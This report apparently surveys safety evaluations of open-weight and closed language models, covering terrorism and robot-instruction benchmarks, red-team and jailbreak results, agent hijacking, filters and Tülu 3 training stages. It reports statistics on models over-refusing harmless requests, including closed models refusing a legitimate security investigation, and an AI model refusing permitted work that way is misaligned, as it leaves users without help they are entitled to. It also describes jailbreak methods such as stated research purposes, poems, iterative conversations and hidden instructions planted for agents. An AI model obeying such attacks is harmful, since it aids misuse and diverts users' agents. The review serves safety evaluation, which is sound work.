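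The study's comparison closest to low-budget alignment paired 14 models that developers had fine-tuned for medical use with their general-purpose counterparts. Several of the medical versions came from university and research groups. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than their counterparts, and the average rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Further training by smaller teams did not consistently make the models less safe, but many of the original models already had very high violation rates and had little room to get worse.

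### GLM-5.2 and the trouble with counting refusals

A second report of a gap concerns Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind proprietary models on cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

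This is a very large difference in willingness, but it is harder to say how much of it is a difference in calibration. "Dual-use" tasks have legitimate as well as harmful uses, so a model that refuses all of them fails some users. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had this problem when investigating an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents. Its head of machine learning and society said in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that advanced closed models refused to help because they mistook the investigation for an attack. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2.

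Zero refusals is still a poor result on offensive hacking tasks. Z.ai is a large laboratory that could afford to train a highly capable model, so lack of money is probably not the main reason. SaferAI's result is better evidence that a developer can release a strong model with little refusal training than that such training is too expensive.

### Terrorism tests with no clear gap

The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism has run the largest recent test in which openness made little difference. It began with a pilot of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes from the pilot that openness does not separate safe models from unsafe ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. But with only four closed models, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate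 average difference between open and closed models.

The second round, in October 2026, ranked 134 models on 627 prompts. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes these as more than 200 requests, each written in three versions that state different purposes. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more severe subjects. CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly, but ENTER.CO, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says that closed models did better on average. Both can be true if the difference was small. Neither account reports a gap close to the 49 points in the robot test.

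The pass marks are less informative than the scores. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Suppose a test has 200 prompts on such subjects and a model gives a complete answer to each with a chance of only 0.5%. It would still fail

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200}\approx63\%$$

of the time. About three in five models failed, which this rule could produce even if most of them refused nearly everything. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice and only two provisionally passed. Both of those were Anthropic's, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, so the very best models were proprietary even though the two groups were similar overall.

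Some small open-weight models scored extremely well, including Llama 3.1 8B (97) and Falcon3-7B (99). Yet every Llama model in the robot test had a violation rate above 60%. This is probably because Meta trained its models to refuse recognisable requests for help with violence, and that training carried over poorly to instructions for a hospital robot. A developer with little money could probably use existing data to train a model to refuse recognisable requests. Covering unfamiliar settings is harder because someone has to think of them first.

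The wording of a request also mattered a great deal. Just under 2% of prompts got a usable response when the user claimed to be a terrorist, compared with 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher, as The National reports. In the pilot, changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the rate from 17% to 42%. Many models evidently rely more on the user's stated purpose than on the content of the request. A test that used only openly malicious prompts would have made all of these models look much safer.

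Tech Against Terrorism's test also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Falcon3-7B's score of 99 shows that it refuses harmful requests about terrorism, but it might also refuse a historian or a content moderator. Many other models in the pilot had the opposite problem. In 15% of the pilot's responses, the model warned the user about the request and then supplied the content anyway. A judge that looked only for refusal language would have marked these responses as safe.

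These results apply to models as their developers released them. All 13 models with their safeguards removed failed, and the version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards scored about 3. Publishing weights carries the risk that someone will remove the refusals, whatever the training budget, so these failures aren't evidence that low-budget post-training produces weaker refusals.

Differences among open-weight models can also be large. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 of them with antisemitic and dangerous prompts. In its *Safety Divide*, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, at 57. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) explains that the score combines how often a model refuses, how often it evades its own safety rules and how often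 it produces harmful content. None of the 17, including Phi-4, refused a prompt about Jews influencing global finance.

Proprietary models share some weaknesses with open ones. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that harmful requests written as hand-crafted poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 open-weight and proprietary models.

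### Refusal calibration in small open models

Most open models refuse too little. Nakao and Takemoto's robot study is the best recent source on this because they rewrote each of its 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one with similar wording and length. Across all 72 models, the over-refusal rate averaged 11.9% and was below 10% for 44 models, while the violation rate averaged 54.4%.

A few small models refuse too many harmless instructions and also respond unsafely to harmful ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions, the highest rate in the study. Like every other Llama model, it also violated the ethical principles on more than 60% of the harmful ones, so it safely refused fewer than 40% of them. It therefore seems to have refused harmless instructions more often than harmful ones. More caution would not make this model usefully safer, because it could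 not reliably tell the two kinds of instruction apart.

Google's medical model medgemma-4b-it shows how unstable the balance between safety and over-refusal can be. It initially over-refused only 7.0% of the time but had a violation rate above 80%. When the researchers added a reminder to the prompt that the model should be responsible, its over-refusal rate rose to 96.3%, yet it still violated the principles on at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions.

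The same reminder did little for the other models with very high violation rates. The average violation rate across the 17 models that received it fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and over-refusal did not change consistently, so in this setting adding a safety instruction did not substitute for training.

Over-refusal isn't mainly a problem of small or cheap models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of the harmless robot instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Within the Claude and Gemini families, versions with lower violation rates tended to refuse more of the harmless instructions, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.82. Across all 72 models, the two rates were not significantly correlated. So there can be a trade-off between avoiding violations and avoiding over-refusal among one developer's models, even though better training improves both measures elsewhere.

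Part of an apparent safety lag can be a different choice about how cautious a model should be, as with Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. That can't explain the lag in a model like Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which does worse than most proprietary models on both measures.

### Separating safety from general capability

A safety test can also unintentionally measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Its title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, deliberately or not.

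They first collected scores for a set of chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, called $PC_1$. The capability score of model $i$ is its position along that combination:

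$$\text{capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They flipped measures such as ASR so that higher always meant safer. A correlation near 100% means the benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as capability does, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

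Scores on chat leaderboards, which some researchers treat as measures of alignment, closely follow capability. MT-Bench had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score and Chatbot Arena had 62.1%, almost the same as their correlations with training compute (79.8% and 61.5%). Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A cheap assistant's good chat score may therefore come largely from a strong base model that another company paid for.

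Ren and colleagues argue that intuition is a poor guide to which safety benchmarks follow capability, so researchers have to measure the correlation each time. Refusal of harmful requests seems to follow capability much less closely than chat quality does. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 had a higher capability score than Llama-2-7B-chat (0.72 against −1.86), yet in HarmBench's tests it complied with 46% of direct requests while Llama-2-7B-chat complied with none. In the robot study, the rank correlation between an open-weight model's size and its safety was 36%, just under the cutoff Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. Size is only a rough stand-in for capability, but it is closely related to training compute, and the correlation between training compute and MT-Bench scores was more than twice as high.

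A safety benchmark that mostly measures capability can make a safety lag appear where there is none, or hide a real one. A small model will do badly on it simply because it is small, so the score is little evidence about its post-training. A model built with a low-budget recipe from a strong base model will score well, even if its developer did no safety work.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar capability. With enough models they could also fit a regression,

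$$\text{safety}_i=a+b\,\text{capability}_i+c\,\text{cheap}_i+\text{error}_i,$$

where $\text{cheap}_i$ is 1 for a low-budget model and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $c$ would then estimate how much less safe low-budget models are than others of the same capability. The published tests contain too few low-budget models to estimate it well. The closest available evidence, the size and date regression from the robot study, covers only open-weight models and leaves out budget entirely.

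## Red-team results on open and closed models

Unlike fixed tests, red-team comparisons are meant to account for attackers who rephrase a request after a refusal and try again. In these comparisons, open-weight models are mostly easier to break than closed ones, sometimes by a very wide margin. There are also large exceptions, which suggest that who developed a model matters more than whether its weights are public.

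### Why a model can pass a fixed test and fail under attack

Let $h(x)$ be 1 if a model gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed test with $n$ harmful requests measures

$$\text{fixed ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i).$$

An attacker can put each request in many different forms and needs only one of them to work. If $A$ is the set of forms within the attacker's reach, including the original wording, the success rate becomes

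$$\text{ASR under attack}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}h(a(x_i)).$$

The second rate is always at least as high as the first, and it can be close to 100% even when the first is zero. Teaching a model to refuse recognisable requests lowers the first rate, but lowering the second is harder because the model has to refuse every form in $A$, including forms that nobody thought of during training. An adaptive attacker can also narrow the search, since even a refusal can contain a hint about what to try next.

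In May 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI, which tests AI systems, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98% to 100% of requests under attack (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

A developer's own tests can miss such weaknesses. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which draws on BBC reporting, Moonshot told Mindgard that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. That can be true even though Mindgard's attack succeeded. Mindgard showed only that the model gave dangerous answers, not that they would work in practice.

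Closed models also comply with harmful requests. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time and disguised ones 86.0%.

*How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (Help Net Security, 2025) describes a test of eight open-weight models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Cisco's researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then ran nearly 500 conversations in which an automated attacker responded to the model's answers. The average attack success rate was in the low teens for single prompts and above 60% for conversations.

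Some of that increase would occur even if the attacker learned nothing, because a conversation offers several chances. If each try succeeds 13% of the time, seven independent tries give

$$1-(1-0.13)^7\approx62\%.$$

Turns in a conversation aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate of how much repetition alone could contribute. Which explanation is right matters little to a user of the model, since an attacker can exploit both.

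Attack success rates across the eight models ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Cisco's researchers attribute the differences largely to the developers' priorities. Some developers say in their documentation that they leave safety to whoever builds on the model, and one developer states in its model card that the model has no moderation mechanisms. A company that says this has chosen not to do the safety work, rather than being unable to afford it.

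With only eight models, though, other explanations are possible. The Gemma model had one billion parameters, so it may sometimes have failed to follow a long conversation or produce a usable answer. Gemma 3 also had the lowest score in the ADL's test of 17 open-weight models, so its good result here may not carry over to other kinds of harm.

### Help with misuse

Cisco tested no closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared open and closed models directly, starting with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

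This very large difference isn't purely between open and closed models, because one of the four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, has open weights. The other three were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss's own rate can be at most 32%, and only if the other three never complied. That would still be far below DeepSeek's rate.

The 94% and 8% also come from a single, well-known type of attack. American developers may have trained their models against it or filtered it out, and a new attack could produce a smaller gap. NIST's announcement presents the findings as proof of American dominance, which is a reason for some caution, but FAR.AI's later result on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is consistent with them.

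CAISI's next large comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was less one-sided. It used 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a count of refusals alone would exaggerate how much they help an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did much worse when nobody stated a malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working software exploits, in runs of up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. In a joint evaluation with the UK's AISI, CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also allow it to help with exploit development.

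These results help explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound malicious, but not requests for the same work presented as an ordinary technical task. Many models in Tech Against Terrorism's test had a similar weakness.

The company Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people to break anonymous models, and it counts the share of attempts that succeed. In Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, from an earlier contest, three open-weight models came last of 22, with rates from 5.9% to 6.5%. The closed model just above them, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 4.7%. This gap would make little difference to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts would break o3-mini 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B, the most robust of the three open models, 70% of the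 time.

The spread is wider among recent models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a November 2026 contest in which the hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% per attempt, and the easiest was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, ten attempts would break the first model 3% of the time and the second 70% of the time, while 500 attempts would break them 78% and nearly 100% of the time. The apparent size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker is assumed to make.

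Closed models also differ from one another. In Gray Swan's test of whether models would help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that these models' safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

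### Hijacked agents

In the attacks so far, the user wants something harmful. Agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and a web browser, also face agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the user means no harm, but someone else hides instructions in material the agent will read and tries to divert it from its task.

Resisting hijacking is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. The agent has to work out whose instructions to follow, and a hidden instruction may look harmless in itself. Safety training aimed at refusals could easily leave an agent vulnerable to hijacking.

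In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

GLM-5.2 did far better the following year. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model, across four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of task and place, it chose the best attack on separate practice cases, as a real attacker might, and then measured the success rate. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated attacker that kept producing new attempts eventually succeeded. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. The automated test used only one malicious task and five runs, so it supports a rough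 ranking at best.

The figures below cover some of the newest models on Gray Swan's tracker. They come from press reports by iAfrica and, for Kimi, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column converts each rate $c$ into a rate per attack, $1-(1-c)^{1/15}$, assuming the 15 attacks are independent.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack |
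|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Open | 94.3% | 17.4% |

Anthropic's models were close behind Google's, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable. The table exaggerates the typical gap because it contains models that journalists singled out, mostly from the two ends of the ranking. Nvidia had the worst result, which a lack of money can't explain, since it is one of the richest companies in the world.

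*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic test of agents, found a more complicated pattern. It simulated more than 50 services, such as email, calendars and online payments. An automated attacker developed attacks against a stand-in agent, people reviewed them, and the researchers then ran them on other agents. A program checked whether the harm had happened in the simulation, for example whether money had left an account. This avoids many of the errors of a judge that reads only the model's answer, since some agents carried out the harmful action and then refused.

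When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded most often against the agent software OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are easier to misuse directly. When a third party was the attacker, the highest success rate was 55.7%, against agents built with Google's framework. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most robust overall, but attacks on it succeeded about a quarter of the time.

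These agents differ in both the model and the software around it, and the headline figures don't separate the effects of the two. Google's poor result here and its excellent one in Gray Swan's tracker also involve different attacks and different generations of Gemini. A closed model therefore won't necessarily do well against hijacking.

### Closed models that break cheaply

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, provides the clearest evidence against treating closed models as one group. It compares four closed models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

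Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe their full method in the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources. A program picked 1,000 combinations of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tested each combination on a small sample of requests first, and used the full set of 360 requests in five domains only for combinations that did well.

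| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Attacker expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A red-team result can therefore depend as much on the attacker's expertise as on the model.

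The zeros for Claude and GPT need some care. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, because

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx5\%.$$

That is why FAR.AI gives a minimum cost for these models instead of calling them secure.

The automated judge was also strict about what it counted as a success. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers. If it missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, just over the 75% threshold for counting as universal. One that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. The test therefore probably missed some strong jailbreaks, possibly including some for Claude and GPT.

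All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to a model's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale, though they note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. Gray Swan's tests, which draw on attacks from its contests, do break recent OpenAI models 1% to 3% of the time on chemical and biological weapons. The leaderboard shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much better protected against common attacks than the other two models, but not how they would do against a skilled attacker who keeps adapting.

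Commercial models differed just as widely in 2025, and evidently not all were robust. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* reported attack success rates ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model, with eight of the ten models above 70%.

New versions also aren't reliably safer than the ones before them. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. The developer seems to have fixed the problem in biology without making the model more robust in general, as one would expect if each kind of attack and each subject needs separate protection.

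Some of the closed models' robustness may come with over-refusal. Timm and colleagues used open-weight language models to rate draft requests for their test because proprietary models often refused.

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. That supports the idea that robustness is expensive, at least for the first companies to achieve it. FAR.AI also argues that every weakness it found has a known defence, which later developers could adopt. It gives no cost figures for either claim. Google could surely have afforded the same investment, so the leaderboard is better evidence of companies' priorities than of what robustness costs.

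### Filters or training

The layered defences of closed models include filters and monitors that run outside the model, so their results don't measure training alone. For a harmful answer to reach the user, the model has to produce it and the filter has to miss it:

$$\text{ASR of the system}=\text{ASR of the model}\times m,$$

where $m$ is the share of the model's harmful answers that get past the filter. With invented numbers, a model that answers 60% of disguised requests behind a filter that misses a tenth of those answers has a system ASR of 6%. An open-weight copy of exactly the same model, without the filter, has an ASR of 60%. A tester would then find a tenfold gap between two models with identical training.

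CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has the same problem as the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' safeguards on, including specialised classifiers where a developer used them. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards.

CAISI disabled the outside safeguards on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests to reduce refusals, which suggests that those safeguards cause a fair number of refusals. Running the same unfiltered versions through the jailbreak and hijacking tests would show how much the models and the outside safeguards each contribute to robustness. That would be about the most useful single addition to the evidence on open and closed models.

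Comparing GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K2.6 isolates training better, because all three ran without outside safeguards in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2's greater resistance to hijacking must therefore come from the model itself. No public hijacking attack succeeded against it, so training alone can evidently protect a model against known attacks of this type. GLM-5.2 is also very capable, and some of its resistance may come from understanding its task better.

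Hosting a model doesn't guarantee an effective filter. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ran on their owners' services, where the owners could add any protection they liked. Struppek and colleagues likewise attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. One of their attacks was already public and had worked on the model's predecessor. It still worked unchanged, although DeepSeek could have blocked it on its service at any time.

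Standing instructions to the model offer weaker protection. Chen and colleagues found that such defences reduced attack success for agents like Claude Code and OpenClaw, but that sophisticated attacks still got through. They recommend controls outside the model that can stop a harmful action before it happens.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) comes close to the comparison that would settle the question. It tests Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter active, and on another company's servers, using the official weights without that filter. The weights are nominally the same, so the training should be too. But only the first version reasoned before answering. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so the filter alone may not explain any difference between the two versions.

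Filters probably explain part of the gap between open and closed models, but not all of it, and how much they explain is unknown. Open-weight models without filters range from very weak to fairly robust, and some closed models are weak even though their owners control them.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights. This precaution doesn't depend on filters or on patching the model after release. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precaution. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. But jailbreaks only bypass refusals, so they can't supply skills the model never learned.

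### The missing low-budget models

As in the fixed tests, almost every open-weight model in these comparisons comes from a large or well-funded company. CAISI puts the July 2026 market value of one such company, Z.ai, at $65 billion. The results don't show how robust a model can be made on a university or nonprofit budget.

The attacks on Vicuna are more relevant to that question, but Vicuna's makers hadn't tried to make it robust. Tülu 3 is more useful because its nonprofit developer trained it for safety, and researchers can run the same jailbreaks on its published checkpoints from each stage of training.

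Cisco's results give some idea of how much resistance to attacks a small team would start with if it built on a finished assistant instead of a base model. Gemma 3 resisted about three quarters of the attacks in long conversations, while Mistral Large 2 resisted almost none. Further training may change that resistance, since medical fine-tuning in the robot study improved safety in some cases and reduced it in others.

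Low-budget teams mostly can't use Moonshot's approach of removing dangerous material before training, because they start from someone else's base model and don't control its pretraining. They can still benefit if the company behind that base model has already removed the material.

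## How safety changes through the training stages of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the end of each post-training stage, so researchers can measure how each stage changes a model's safety while its size and pretraining stay the same. In both families, supervised fine-tuning makes the model much safer and DPO then makes it somewhat less safe. The effect of reinforcement learning varies.

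### What goes into each stage

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. About 111,000 of the 939,000 requests in the SFT data, or 12%, teach the model when not to comply. Most come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two public collections of harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised. The rest come from CoCoNot, which also covers requests that a model can't properly answer, such as incomplete questions. All three sets build on earlier work by members of the team, so most of this data already existed. The team replaced the original answers in WildGuardMix, which came from a weaker model, with answers from GPT-4o, so Tülu 3 learned to refuse partly by imitating a proprietary model.

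The DPO data contains 271,000 pairs of answers for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B. Up to 64,000 of the prompts behind these pairs are about safety. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness, and the answer with the highest mean became the preferred one. None of the roughly 30,000 prompts in RLVR was about safety.

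The final training runs for the 8B model took 192 GPU-hours for SFT, 80 for DPO and 520 for RLVR. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo 3, this comes to about $1,600, not counting experiments or data production.

For Olmo 3, the institute pretrained its own base model and then split post-training into branches. Instruct models answer directly, while Think models write out their reasoning first. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Think models improved at every stage, and that the Instruct models outperform Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of similar size. Their main comparison for the largest Think model covers maths, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but not safety.

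### The developers' scores for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues measure a model's safety as its average score on six tests. Each score is the percentage of prompts the model handles correctly. The model should refuse harmful prompts, and two of the tests also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which it should answer. The chat score below is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and IFEval tests precise instruction following.

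| Model | Stage | Chat | MATH | IFEval | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 12.4 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| | DPO | 33.5 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| | RLVR | 34.5 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 26.3 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 94.4 |
| | DPO | 49.6 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| | RLVR | 49.8 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | SFT | 30.4 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| | DPO | 49.8 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
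| | RLVR | 51.4 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the 8B model's chat score by 21 points and its MATH score by more than 10, while its safety score fell by 6. RLVR then raised each of the helpfulness measures by between one and two points and lowered safety by nearly two. The 405B model's safety score fell by only about two points in DPO and rose by one in RLVR.

More than half of the 8B model's net loss comes from one test, which combines harmful requests with well-known handwritten jailbreaks. The model refused 88.3% of these combined prompts after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. Its refusal rate on HarmBench's direct requests fell only from 98.4% to 94.7%. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. DPO and RLVR therefore mostly preserved refusals of direct requests and probably reduced over-refusal, but removed much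 of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The 70B model shows the same pattern, with refusals on the jailbreak test falling from 93.7% to 67.7%.

Lambert and colleagues also repeated the 8B model's SFT without the safety data. The safety average dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while the chat score stayed at 12.4 and most other scores hardly changed. So at this stage, adding safety data barely reduced helpfulness. The model trained without it still scored about the same on safety as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base. Its other training data contains many answers from GPT-4o and other strong models, so it probably learned some refusals from them.

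Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the safety average slightly, to 95.2, but lowered the chat score from 12.4 to 7.5.

The finished models compare well with the assistants that Lambert and colleagues chose as rivals:

| Model | Developer | Chat | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 34.5 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 24.2 | 75.2 |
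| Tülu 3 70B | Allen Institute for AI | 49.8 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Meta | 33.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Alibaba | 47.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 49.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 47.3 | 91.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Allen Institute for AI | 51.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 53.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 65.0 | 90.9 |

In 2023, Vicuna matched Llama-2-chat in chat but was far less safe. Tülu 3 scores higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants in both chat and safety at 8B and 70B. The 70B model also ties with GPT-4o mini in chat and scores a little higher on safety. It shows a small safety lag against Claude 3.5 Haiku, scoring 2.5 points higher in chat and 3.5 points lower in safety. Tülu 3 405B trails GPT-4o on both measures, and by much more in chat.

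### Training data that resembles the tests

These scores probably overstate how safe Tülu 3 is. Two of the six tests are the test sets of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the same collections that supplied most of its safety training data. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that shared long runs of words with the tests, which came to 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. This removed near-copies, but the remaining prompts still match the tests in style and kinds of harm. The team also kept a set of unseen tests for every skill except safety, so it did not check how far its choices suited these six tests in particular.

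Without the two related tests, Tülu 3 8B averages 83.9 on the other four and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 74.8, so Tülu 3 8B's lead barely changes. But Tülu 3 70B drops to 86.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B rises to 90.8, which reverses their order. Tülu 3 70B's 3.4-point lead over GPT-4o mini is small enough that it could also disappear.

### Attacks on the Tülu 3 checkpoints

Independent researchers have since attacked the checkpoints with methods that Tülu 3's developers didn't use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) tested the 8B model after each stage on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. It used three types of attack: an automated search that needs the model's weights, rewriting of the request by another language model, and fixed templates. Each attack had up to ten tries per request and stopped at the first success.

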